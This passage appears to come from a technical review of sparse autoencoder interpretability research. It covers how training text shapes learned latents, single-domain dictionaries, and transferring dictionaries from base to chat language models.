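The problem may also affect models other than Qwen. The project began when Krzyzanowski noticed that representing the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B takes many latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary, which DeepMind had trained on pretraining text. That observation did not include a comparison with a dictionary trained on chat.

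The result also comes from ReLU dictionaries, and TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries might respond differently to a change of corpus. It covers only one concept, refusal, which was chosen because chat logs contain many examples of it. The Pile dictionary would presumably be the better of the two on a concept that is common in web text and rare in conversation.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the directions for several kinds of refusal and non-compliance differ geometrically, although steering along any of them makes a model refuse more. A dictionary could therefore closely match the refusal direction from these 64 pairs but match another less well.

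Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used SAEs to try to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Classifiers that used an SAE's latents did worse than an ordinary linear classifier that used the whole activation, and fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

### Matching latents across corpora in GPT-2

The refusal test shows what happened to one concept, but not how much of the two dictionaries agreed. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025) reports counts of matching latents for GPT-2 small. The corpora were TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple stories, and three broad collections made up largely of web text. For each latent in one dictionary, the post looks for the most similar decoder direction in the other and counts a match if the similarity is above a threshold:

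| Pair of corpora | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |
| TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |

When only the seed changed, at least 55 per cent of latents had a match. The post concludes that the corpus affects the dictionary more than the seed, the SAE's design or its sparsity does. Its matching method allows several latents to share a partner, which may make all of these percentages slightly too high. But *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used one-to-one pairs and a threshold of 0.7 on the same model and found a similar seed baseline of 54 per cent for the Pile and 52 per cent for FineWeb.

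The low figures for TinyStories are unsurprising, because simple stories lack most of the topics found on the web. The low figures for pairs of web corpora are more surprising, because the Pile and RedPajama are both broad and their most common features should be much the same. If the runs with different seeds used identical text, this may have inflated the seed baseline and so account for part of the gap.

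The baseline match rate between seeds also depends on the corpus. Cho and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds on Pythia 2.8B, a base model. With text the model had generated itself, 29 per cent of latents matched, but with FLAN, a collection of instruction-following tasks, only 13 per cent did. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, the shares were 71 and 61 per cent. A fair comparison of two corpora therefore needs a seed baseline for each. If dictionaries trained on one corpus vary greatly between seeds, few of their latents will match those from the other corpus, even when both corpora contain the same concepts.

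### Five corpora for two embedding models

Peng and colleagues present a more optimistic result. Their atomic theory predicts that dictionaries trained on different text will share the features that are common in both. To test this, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents, with 64 active per text, on the Gemini and Nemotron embedding models. They used five corpora, all built from 13 collections of questions, answers and passages:

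- a full corpus with all 13 collections, about 90 million embedded texts
- six collections that use Wikipedia, with 42 million texts
- six collections that do not use Wikipedia, with 20 million
- a random six of these twelve collections, with 37 million
- the other six, with 25 million

The thirteenth collection is multilingual and appears only in the full corpus. Each dictionary was trained on about 2 billion examples drawn repeatedly from its corpus, so the amount of training does not explain any disagreement between them.

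Across ten pairs of corpora for each model, between 26 and 59 per cent of latents had a one-to-one match with a similarity of at least 0.7. Most of these pairs share data, so the upper end of the range probably overstates the agreement between dictionaries trained on unrelated corpora. The only pairs with no collection in common are Wikipedia with non-Wikipedia and the two random halves. The full corpus contains all the others. The Wikipedia corpus and the first random half share three collections, which supply 74 per cent of the texts in one and 84 per cent in the other.

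Even the two separate pairs are fairly similar. Both consist mainly of questions and their accompanying passages or answers, so they differ less than web pages and chat logs do. Other question collections may also cover many of the same subjects as Wikipedia, even when they contain no text from it.

### The control with principal components

Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison with principal component analysis (PCA) to check whether the corpora are so alike that any method would find the same directions in them. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. They computed 3,072 components for Gemini and 4,096 for Nemotron on each corpus. At most 15 per cent of the components matched between two corpora, and the median was 1 per cent.

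This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that similar text by itself makes every method return the same directions. Something about sparse dictionaries must make them more repeatable. Chance also could not produce so many similarities of 0.7 or more.

But PCA is a weak baseline. If many components have nearly the same variance, a slight change in the data can rotate them among themselves, so that each points in a new direction even though together they span almost the same space. The experiment shows signs of this instability, since the PCA scores do not exceed 15 per cent even for pairs of corpora that share most of their texts. The low scores therefore do not show that the corpora are very different, and the PCA control cannot establish how much of the SAEs' agreement depends on the similarity of the text.

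Peng and colleagues also checked whether the matches depended on their matching rule. When they counted only pairs in which neither latent had another partner above the threshold, 25 to 57 per cent of latents still matched. Groups of near-identical latents therefore account for little of the agreement.

Their other check matched latents by when they fire rather than by direction. They ran both dictionaries on the same texts and counted pairs of latents whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.7. The match rate was 22 to 49 per cent for Gemini and 29 to 61 per cent for Nemotron. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the two kinds of match can disagree. Even if both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire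 together.

The corpus in which all Latin is legal maxims is an example of the second case. If two dictionaries each have separate latents for Latin and for maxims, the Latin latent in one fires on exactly the same tokens of this corpus as the maxim latent in the other, although their directions differ. On text with other kinds of Latin, the two latents would fire on different tokens. Matching by firing therefore depends on the test text, unlike matching by direction. Both methods give similar totals for Gemini and Nemotron, which is reassuring, but the totals do not show whether the same latents pass both tests.

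### Comparison with a change of seed

Peng and colleagues measured seed baselines for Gemini on the full corpus, and found that 87.0 per cent of latents matched at a width of 4,096 and 54.5 per cent at 32,768. They did not measure a baseline at 16,384, the width of the dictionaries in the corpus test. If the share falls by the same number of points with each doubling of width, that baseline would be about 65 per cent.

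Compared with this rough baseline, changing the corpus removed between a tenth and three fifths of the matches that remain when only the seed changes. Much of the disagreement between corpora would therefore have occurred even if the training text had been identical, especially for the pairs that agreed most. The text made a large difference for the pairs that agreed least. Nemotron has no seed baseline at any width, so the estimate may not hold for it.

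In GPT-2, switching from one web corpus to another removed about half of the matches, and switching from web text to simple stories removed most of them. The embedding models may have kept more matches because their corpora shared data or at least a style, or because embeddings are a different kind of representation from GPT-2's residual stream. No experiment described here has separated these causes. A direct way to separate them would be to repeat Peng and colleagues' test on a residual stream, with corpora that share no sources.

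### Common features recur and rare ones depend on the corpus

Both sets of results make sense if a dictionary mostly represents what is common in its text. Peng and colleagues tested this on the two pairs of corpora with no shared collections. They measured how often each latent in one dictionary fired strongly in each corpus and took the lower of the two frequencies as its score, so a latent scored high only if it was common in both. They then checked whether this score predicted which latents had a match in the other dictionary.

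The score distinguished matched latents from unmatched ones well in all eight comparisons. A randomly chosen matched latent scored higher than a randomly chosen unmatched one 84 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Removing latents that never fired strongly in one of the corpora hardly changed these percentages.

Part of the effect may arise because rare latents are harder to reproduce under any change, not just a change of text. In the same models, frequency also predicted, about 80 to 92 per cent of the time at the larger widths tested, which latents persisted when the dictionary grew wider and the corpus stayed the same. A stricter test would compare latents that are equally common in the first corpus, to see whether those that are rare in the second are more likely to be missing from the dictionary trained on it.

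The refusal result looks like a case of exactly this kind, since the ends of harmful requests are frequent in chat logs and rare on the web. There are two ways for a rare feature to be missing from a dictionary. It may never occur in the training activations at all. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, note that if a feature occurs on a share $p$ of tokens and the samples are independent, the chance that $U$ activations contain no example of it is

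$$(1-p)^U$$

With 400 million tokens, a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would be absent about two thirds of the time. One that occurs once in a million would appear about 400 times and would almost certainly be present. In real text, a rare topic tends to fill a few documents and be missing from all the others, so its features are more likely to be absent than these estimates suggest. Repeating the same activations gives the SAE more training on the features they contain but cannot add a missing one.

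A feature can also occur many times and still get no latent because the dictionary has too few of them. Templeton and colleagues' rule gives a dictionary with 32,768 live latents an even chance of including a concept that occurs about once in 33,000 tokens, or 12,000 times in 400 million. The rule comes from a different model, so the figure is only a guide, but it suggests that a wide range of features appear hundreds or thousands of times in the Pile and are still too rare to get a latent.

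Suppose that one conversation in 20 contains a harmful request and that the average conversation has 500 tokens. The end of a harmful request then occurs once in 10,000 tokens of chat logs, which is well above the threshold. If it occurs only once in a million tokens of the Pile, it is far below the threshold, and a dictionary trained on the Pile would need about a million live latents to have an even chance of including it. These invented frequencies illustrate how a latent could be easy to find with one corpus and very hard to find with another, even though the model is the same.

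More web text would probably not have helped. Koriagin and colleagues varied the number of distinct activations while keeping the total amount of training fixed. For dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, explained variance was within half a percentage point of its best value with at least 40 million distinct activations, a tenth of what Kissane and colleagues used. Individual latents can keep changing after reconstruction has levelled off, but extra text of the same kind doesn't change how often a feature occurs. The remaining options, both named by Kissane and colleagues, are to train a much wider dictionary on varied text or to use text in which the concept of interest is common.

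Frequency also explains why the Pile dictionary scored so well on chat logs. Features of grammar, spelling and everyday vocabulary are common in both corpora, so either dictionary can represent them, and they account for much of the variance. Refusal affects few tokens even in chat logs, so missing it barely lowers the score. A dictionary can share many latents with another and reconstruct the other's training text almost as well, yet still lack a latent that a researcher is looking for.

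## What does training a dictionary on a single domain gain and lose?

If a concept is too rare in web text to get a latent, a researcher can train on text where it is common. There are several ways to do this for a whole domain, such as medicine or chemistry. They differ in the text they use and in what training changes:

| Method | Text | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain text only | The domain | A new dictionary |
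| Fine-tuning | The domain | All latents of a finished general dictionary |
| Second dictionary | The domain | A small extra dictionary, fitted to the general one's errors |
| Reweighting | The domain, with badly reconstructed examples counting for more | All latents of a general dictionary |
| Mixing | General text plus extra domain text | A new dictionary |
| Self-generated text | Whatever the language model writes unprompted | A new dictionary |

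The language model stays the same in every case. These methods usually improve reconstruction on domain text, but few of the experiments also measured the effect on other text.

### Training only on medical questions

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that a dictionary of fixed width should devote its latents to one domain. They say broad text forces an SAE to represent the most common patterns and leaves little room for specialised ones. They also attribute feature splitting and absorption to broad text, and expect narrow text to reduce both.

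One study combined six public collections of medical questions into a corpus of about 195,000 examples and 50 million tokens. It trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with between 16,000 and a million latents, and compared them with Gemma Scope. The medical dictionaries explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance at every sparsity and recovered more of the loss. Each was trained on 49 million tokens, about a hundredth as many as the narrowest Gemma Scope dictionaries.

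The medical latents include ones for infectious mononucleosis, taste and the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope latents that O'Neill and colleagues list for the same text include ones for "often", "get" and the articles "a" and "an". The two lists differ more in subject matter than in clarity, since automated descriptions predict the latents in both about equally well, with scores between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1.

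Over a larger sample, the medical latents scored higher on interpretability. However, the medical dictionary had about 65,000 latents and the Gemma Scope dictionary about 32,000, and wider dictionaries tend to have more specific latents. The comparison also excluded latents with fewer than 250 examples, which left out the rarest concepts, the main reason to specialise. O'Neill and colleagues report no measurements of splitting or absorption, so their prediction about those remains untested. They also say that steering with the medical latents is more precise, but give no results.

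### The choice of test text

The interpretability tests used the medical corpus for both dictionaries, and the reconstruction comparison appears to have used medical text too, which favours the medical dictionary. Kissane and colleagues trained dictionaries on chat logs and on web text, and each did better on its own kind of text. A medical dictionary should have a larger advantage because its training text is much narrower.

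The result is still useful for studying how a model handles medical questions, since it shows that Gemma Scope misses a good deal there. It does not show that the medical dictionary is better overall, because O'Neill and colleagues report no scores on other text. They also describe no separate test set, and they trained on nearly all of the corpus.

### How many latents describe exam questions?

About 94 per cent of the examples come from one collection of entrance exam questions, and nearly all the rest are also multiple choice. Each example joins the question, options, correct answer and any explanation into one string with the same layout. O'Neill and colleagues argue that this uniformity means the dictionary does not have to learn many features of text structure.

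A uniform layout probably has fewer structural features than a mixture of layouts, but each one becomes very common. The average example has about 256 tokens, so if it has four options, an option begins about once every 64 tokens. A feature that common would probably get a latent in almost any dictionary. The decoder's offset could absorb a feature present on every token, but not one that marks a position in the layout, because such a feature switches on and off within each example.

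O'Neill and colleagues do not say how many of their latents represent the exam-question format. One of their examples responds to words that introduce exceptions, such as "except". Exam questions often ask which option is the exception, so this latent may reflect the format as much as the medicine. One could test this directly by rewriting the same medical facts as ordinary prose and seeing which latents stop firing.

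Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) ran a test of this kind for physics in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They scored their dictionaries on physics papers and on physics instructions, which have a different format. Repeated training on a small sample of papers improved the score on papers but lowered it on instructions, probably because the dictionary had overfitted to the papers' structure.

### Does a small error mean that no features are missing?

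O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a reasonably sized dictionary can learn "all required features" of its domain. Their main evidence comes from the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$. They fit the linear map that best predicts $e$ from the activation $x$ and measure $R^2$, the share of the error's variance that the map explains. If a dictionary lacks a common feature, the error contains that feature's direction whenever the feature occurs, and a linear map can predict much of it. The medical dictionaries' errors were less predictable than Gemma Scope's, so Gemma Scope seems to lack some directions that are common in medical text and present in the medical dictionaries.

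The test is much weaker for rare features. Suppose a dictionary lacks a feature of strength 1 that occurs on a share $p$ of tokens. A linear map can estimate the feature's strength from the activation, but other features interfere with the estimate. If the interference has variance $v$ and is independent of the feature, the best linear prediction has

$$R^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p)+v}$$

With $v = 0.01$, this is 90 per cent for a feature active on a tenth of tokens, but only 1 per cent for a feature active on one token in 10,000. A dictionary could therefore lack thousands of rare features while its error looked almost entirely nonlinear. Rare features also add little to the total error, so explained variance could be high even without them.

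O'Neill and colleagues also add the linear prediction to the reconstruction and measure how much of the activation's variance is still unexplained. This remainder was larger for the medical dictionaries, although the paper describes it as smaller. Suppose Gemma Scope leaves 30 per cent unexplained and the linear map recovers 22 points of that, so 8 per cent remains. If the medical dictionary leaves 12 per cent and the map recovers 2 points, 10 per cent remains, even though the medical dictionary is better on its own. A larger remainder is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing important is missing.

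The widest medical dictionaries probably also had too little text. In their study of training data for Llama 3.1 8B, Koriagin and colleagues found that a dictionary of about 16,000 latents needed 20 million distinct activations to come close to its best explained variance, and one of 128,000 needed 160 million. If this trend continued, a million latents would need over a billion activations. Dictionaries of about 32,000 latents needed at least as much data on narrow text as on web text, with 80 million activations for mathematical text and 40 million for both Python code and web text. Individual latents need even more data to settle. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, dictionaries trained on much less data often came close to the reconstruction of one trained on 500 million tokens, but the match between latents kept improving as the data increased.

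Even a complete dictionary for this corpus of exam questions would not cover all of medicine. The questions contain little of what appears in ward notes or in messages from worried patients, and a model may represent that material differently.

### Fine-tuning or a second dictionary

Instead of starting again, a researcher can keep a general dictionary and continue training it on domain text. Another option is to freeze it and train a small second dictionary to predict its errors. The second dictionary receives the activation $x$ and outputs an estimate of the error:

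$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{res}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}})$$

The final reconstruction is $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$. This version has no decoder offset, so it adds nothing when none of its latents fire.

An experiment on Gemma 2B compared both methods with a small dictionary trained from scratch, using 1 to 10 million tokens of textbooks on a single subject. The fine-tuned dictionary and the one trained from scratch preserved the model's predictions slightly better than the third. But fine-tuning hardly changed the general latents, and the passages that activated them most stayed the same, so a researcher reading them would learn nothing new about physics, for example.

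The second dictionary's latents activated less often on web text and were less similar to the general latents. Two blinded raters also judged them more specific to the subject than those of a dictionary trained from scratch. A second dictionary is therefore better for finding new features, while fine-tuning or training from scratch is better for reconstruction. The experiment covered only one model and a few subjects.

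The low similarity is partly a result of the method. Suppose a missing feature has a similarity of 0.6 to an existing latent, and that latent already reconstructs as much of the feature as it can. The remainder is at right angles to the latent, so a new latent fitted to the remainder has a similarity of 0 to the old one and only 0.8 to the feature. A latent in a second dictionary can therefore be less similar to the existing latents than the feature it represents, and its direction may be wrong for steering.

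### Measured losses on general text

In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) tested the two methods on a much larger scale, with a billion tokens for each domain. Their general dictionary for Qwen 2.5 7B used about 50 latents per token. The second dictionary, which they call SAE Boost, had 1,024 latents and used an average of five per token in training.

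They also tried two other ways of adding 1,024 latents. One added new latents directly to the general dictionary and trained only those. The other fine-tuned the whole dictionary, then copied the latents that had changed most back into the original. The table gives explained variance on general text, followed by explained variance on the domain:

| Method | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|
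| General dictionary | 71.9% / 57.1% | 71.9% / 45.5% | 71.9% / 69.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.8% / 83.7% | 51.7% / 82.9% | 51.5% / 85.0% |
| New latents only | 71.4% / 72.6% | 70.8% / 74.1% | 71.6% / 77.4% |
| Most changed latents | 71.5% / 59.0% | 70.2% / 50.5% | 71.9% / 70.3% |
| SAE Boost | 71.9% / 71.6% | 71.9% / 72.5% | 71.9% / 77.4% |

Full fine-tuning gave the best scores on every domain, but it lowered explained variance on general text by 20 to 27 points. The fine-tuned dictionaries also used 66 to 95 latents per token on general text, up from 50. A dictionary trained only on medical questions could perform similarly on general text, or worse because it never trained on any.

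Fine-tuning hardly changed the latents in the textbook experiment, which used at most 10 million tokens. In the other experiment, fine-tuning on a billion tokens made the dictionary much worse on general text. So the effect seems to depend heavily on the number of tokens, although the two experiments also used different models and SAE designs.

SAE Boost greatly improved performance on the domains while keeping nearly all of the general performance. Qwen's prediction loss on Russian text was 4.72 with the general dictionary alone and 2.06 with the second dictionary added. Training only new latents gave similar or slightly better domain scores, but used more latents per token and lost up to one point on general text.

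A second dictionary can worsen the reconstruction of general text if it is trained too briefly. Koriagin and colleagues found that with fewer than 100 million training tokens, it could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31 per cent. After 200 million tokens, the effect was below 1 per cent. The second dictionaries in the textbook experiment were trained on far fewer tokens, and that experiment did not measure reconstruction on general text.

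### Giving rare examples more weight

Even within a domain, the average loss favours common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues tried to correct this by starting with a 9,200-token sample of physics papers and searching a web corpus for related text until they had 13.9 million tokens. They then fine-tuned a general dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B on this text. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by shared words, especially when the test text had a different format.

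The second step replaces the average loss with a tilted loss. For $N$ examples with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$ and a tilt $t$, it is

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

When $t$ is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 1 and a tenth has a loss of 5. The average is 1.4, but with $t = 1$ the tilted loss is 2.85. The tenth example then has 86 per cent of the weight in the next update, instead of 10 per cent.

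With the tilted loss, the latents covered more of the rare words in physics papers, and automated descriptions predicted their activity better. Without it, the specialised latents were no more interpretable than those of the general dictionary after further training on web text. This conflicts with the result for medical questions, though the models and designs differ. The tilt also made latents broader, so they were better for detecting concepts than for fine control. High loss can come from garbled text or unusual formatting as well as from rare concepts, and the tilted loss gives these more weight too.

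Muhamed and colleagues also tested specialised dictionaries, trained with the ordinary loss, on a practical task. They used a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it had learned to rely on gender. They removed the latents most responsible for this. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession was then 76.0 per cent with the general dictionaries and 88.5 per cent with the specialised ones.

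Most of this advantage disappeared when Muhamed and colleagues retrained the classifier after removing the latents, leaving scores of 89.0 and 89.5 per cent. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so this task may not need a dictionary at all. The specialised training helped more when the dictionaries had fewer latents. With dictionaries an eighth as wide, it raised the worst-group accuracy from 48.6 to 78.8 per cent before any retraining of the classifier.

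### Mixing domain text into a general corpus

A researcher can also keep the general corpus and add text about the subject of interest. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a preliminary test on Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, but few were specific to biological weapons. The most relevant concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and drugs. The researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the corpus and trained a new dictionary. Its most useful latent for recognising harmful prompts responded to discussion of modifying pathogens.

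Adding a small share of domain text to general text can make domain concepts much more frequent in the training data. Suppose a concept occurs once in 100 million tokens of general text and once in 10,000 tokens of domain text. If domain text makes up 1 per cent of the mixture, the concept occurs about once in a million tokens, 100 times as often as before. Features that occur only in general text become 1 per cent rarer. The dictionary still needs enough latents to represent a concept that occurs once in a million tokens, but it should lose far less on general text than one trained only on the domain. Anthropic's note reports neither the share of added text nor any scores on general text.

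In a follow-up, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE latents to recognise harmful prompts about biology. Adding synthetic biology text to the SAE's training corpus improved the results on every test set except the one with prompts written by people. The classifiers' training data were also synthetic, so the added text may have helped the SAE represent the style of synthetic prompts as well as their subject.

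For example, one latent responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics, and the classifier treated it as a sign that a prompt was harmless. It fired on 10 to 15 per cent of the prompts in three of the synthetic test sets, mostly on harmless ones. Removing it lowered the scores on most synthetic sets but made no difference on the prompts written by people.

Some of the gains extended beyond one format. With a dictionary trained on text that was 90 per cent biology, the classifier scored 0.96 on prompts translated into other languages or encodings, compared with 0.90 for a classifier that used the raw activations. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

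Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier only on an SAE's reconstruction errors for Claude 3 Sonnet. It performed about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or on the model's full activations. They suggest that the L1 penalty makes the latents' activations too low, which leaves a little of every feature in the error. Whatever the cause, information about a domain can remain in the error even when the latents seem to represent that domain well.

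### Text written by the model itself

Cho and colleagues train each dictionary on text generated by the language model itself instead of choosing a corpus. They prompt the model with only the beginning-of-sequence token, collect about 100 million tokens of output for most models, and train a TopK dictionary on the resulting activations. They do this to exclude text that the model has not learned to handle, which might produce latents that reflect the corpus more than the model.

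The benefits were mixed. In 12 of 18 tests, classifiers did better on activations reconstructed by the dictionaries trained on self-generated text than by those trained on web text. But the web dictionaries were usually more repeatable across seeds. Cho and colleagues also counted "fake features", latents that fire on more than a tenth of random token sequences. Training on self-generated text gave a lower share of these in five of seven models. The name is somewhat misleading, because a latent that fires often on random tokens could still represent something general that the model computes.

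Self-generated text is also less varied than its wide vocabulary suggests. Text from Gemma 2B contained 93 per cent of the model's vocabulary, but only 0.4 per cent of the vocabulary ever appeared as the first token. Concepts the model seldom mentions unprompted remain rare, so self-generated text doesn't replace domain text for studying a particular subject. Cho and colleagues suggest using self-generated text for models in fields such as biology and robotics, where data are expensive.

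### One wide dictionary or several narrow ones?

The case for training on a single domain is strongest for rare concepts. Judging by Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, a general dictionary must be enormous to capture them, while one trained on text where they are common can be far smaller. A reader commenting on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* similarly says that SAEs find the features of whatever dataset they are trained on, and gives the example of an SAE trained only on chess.

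A very wide general dictionary is useful when researchers don't know which domain matters. They can choose medical text to study medicine, but an unexpected behaviour may depend on a feature nobody thought to look for. Broad text also helps researchers interpret latents. A latent that seems to represent viral infection in medical text may also fire on computer viruses, which a medical corpus would not show. Separate specialist dictionaries are also hard to compare, because their latents differ even where the domains overlap.

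It is uncertain how much computation a complete general dictionary would take. Extrapolating from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that it could take more than training the language model itself. But the extrapolated trend can't continue indefinitely, because a model with a finite number of parameters can represent only a finite number of features.

A possible compromise is to add several small domain dictionaries to a general one. When Koriagin and colleagues used their chemistry, Russian and UN dictionaries together, explained variance on general text fell by less than a point, and each domain kept nearly all of its gain. Someone still has to choose the domains. None of these experiments compared such a combination with a single general dictionary that had the same total number of latents and amount of training, so it is unclear how much of the gain a wider general dictionary could match.

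## Does a dictionary trained on a base model work on the chat model?

A base model becomes a chat model through fine-tuning, which is further training on instructions and conversations. Developers may fine-tune the same base model many times, and training a new dictionary for each version would take a lot of compute. The base model's dictionary should still work if fine-tuning only changes when existing features fire, but it should work less well if fine-tuning changes the features' directions or adds new features.

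### Transfer on the same text

The group behind the refusal tests, in which the right text mattered more than the right version of the model, had looked at transfer separately in July 2024. They trained one SAE on Mistral-7B and another on its chat version, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Both had about 131,000 latents, covered the residual stream at layer 16 and used text from the Pile. They then tested each SAE on both models, again with text from the Pile, leaving out a few tokens with unusually long activations:

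| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 95 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Chat model | Base model | 72 | 96.82% | 52.6% |
| Chat model | Chat model | 101 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Base model | Chat model | 126 | 98.85% | 60.9% |

On the chat model, the base SAE recovers almost as much of the loss as the chat SAE, but it explains 8 points less of the variance and uses 25 more latents per token. Transfer in the other direction is worse. On the base model, the chat SAE explains about 15 points less of the variance than the base SAE does.

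### Why do the two scores disagree?

Part of the disagreement between the two scores comes from the scale. Replacing the activations with zeros raises the chat model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, and this high baseline makes high scores for loss recovered easy to get. It is more informative to compare what the SAEs fail to capture, and the two scores are much closer when compared this way. The base SAE fails to recover 1.15 per cent of the loss and the chat SAE 0.99 per cent, so the base SAE increases the loss by about 16 per cent more. The base SAE also leaves 39.1 per cent of the variance unexplained, which is 27 per cent more than the chat SAE's 30.8 per cent.

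They still differ because they weight errors differently. Explained variance counts an error equally in every direction, but the model's predictions depend on some directions much more than others. For a small reconstruction error $e$, the change in the loss is approximately

$$g^\top e + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top Q\,e$$

where $g$ and $Q$ hold the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activation. If $e$ lies in a direction that later layers mostly ignore, both terms are close to zero, so the error lowers explained variance without affecting the predictions.

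On the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base SAE recovered 97.6 per cent of the loss and the chat SAE 95.8 per cent, although the base SAE explained 59 per cent of the variance and the chat SAE 76 per cent. The scale of the scores cannot explain this, because they rank the SAEs in opposite orders. The base SAE's errors must be larger but matter less to the model's predictions.

The Pile is also an easy test, since a chat model differs most from its base model in conversation. The group therefore had Mistral-7B-Instruct reply to about 50 instructions and tested both SAEs on the replies. The base SAE recovered 97.4 per cent of the loss and the chat SAE 97.7 per cent. Even so, both SAEs roughly tripled the model's loss on its own replies, from 0.16 to 0.49 with the base SAE and 0.46 with the chat SAE. Using the base SAE instead of the chat SAE therefore raised the loss much less than inserting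 either SAE did.

### Where transfer fails

The tokens left out of these tests make up less than 1 per cent of the total. In Mistral's chat model, about half of them are the marker that starts a sequence, and nearly all the rest are line breaks. When the tests include them, the base SAE's explained variance on the chat model falls from 61 to 32 per cent for Mistral, and from 59 to −160 per cent for Qwen. A negative score means the reconstruction is worse than always guessing the average activation. These few tokens can have such a large effect because an activation ten times as long, with the same relative error, adds a hundred times as much squared error.

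On Gemma v1 2B, transfer failed even without these tokens. The base SAE recovered only 25 per cent of the chat model's loss and used 219 latents per token, compared with 39 on the base model. The chat SAE did even worse on the base model. It used almost 7,000 latents per token and made the predictions far worse than replacing the activations with zeros would. The group's explanation is that fine-tuning changed this model's weights by an unusually large amount.

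*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* suggests a cheap way to predict such failures, which is to compare the two models' activations on the same text before trying the SAE. The post examined a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics and a version of Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned for Python code:

| | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma v1 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
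| Average similarity of activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Loss added by the SAE, base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Loss added by the SAE, fine-tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Average correlation of a latent's scores in the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

Dictionaries transferred well between models with similar activations, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a rule. The Python model had also been fine-tuned twice, because its developer started from the chat version of Gemma. About 10 per cent of the sampled Gemma latents still had a correlation above 0.8. Some latents may therefore keep their meaning in a dictionary that no longer reconstructs the activations, although according to the post this could be noise.

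Transfer can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Base and chat SAEs affected the chat model's predictions almost equally at every layer tested except the deepest. Fine-tuning may change that layer most because it is closest to the output.

### Repairing a dictionary

When transfer is imperfect, a little more training on the chat model's activations can improve the scores. For Mistral, training the base SAE on activations from another 5 million tokens of the Pile raised explained variance from 32 to 65 per cent, with the unusual tokens included. The chat SAE, trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, reached 69 per cent. For Qwen, training on 2.5 million activations raised explained variance from −160 to 74 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for training from scratch.

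They did not check whether the latents remained interpretable. In the textbook experiment, fine-tuning an SAE on a similar number of tokens hardly changed what its latents responded to. Such brief fine-tuning may therefore correct the scale and offset of the reconstruction without adding latents for anything new the chat model has learned.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used the same approach for a large public collection of SAEs for Gemma 3. Each chat SAE starts as a copy of the base SAE and then trains on conversations, with prompts from public datasets and replies generated by Gemma. McDougall and colleagues say this kind of transfer usually doesn't require replacing many latents, but they give no transfer scores.

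Starting the chat SAEs from copies of the base SAEs makes it easy to see how each latent has changed, but the base SAEs are trained on pretraining text and the chat SAEs on conversations, so the text changes along with the model. To separate the two effects, a researcher could train another copy of each base SAE on the same conversations, using the base model's activations. Changes that appear in both copies would reflect the text.

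*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) also starts from a base SAE. It adapts the SAE to a version of the model that accepts images as well as text, then looks for changed latents that respond mainly to images.

### Moving a dictionary between models of different sizes

An SAE cannot be applied directly to a larger model, because the activations have more dimensions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, get around this by fitting two affine maps, each a matrix multiplication plus an offset. One map, $T_\uparrow$, predicts the larger model's activations from the smaller model's, and the other, $T_\downarrow$, does the reverse. An SAE from the smaller model then works on an activation $x$ from the larger one as follows:

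$$\hat{x} = T_\uparrow\big(\text{SAE}(T_\downarrow(x))\big)$$

Since the maps are affine, the whole procedure is equivalent to a new SAE for the larger model, with transformed encoder and decoder weights.

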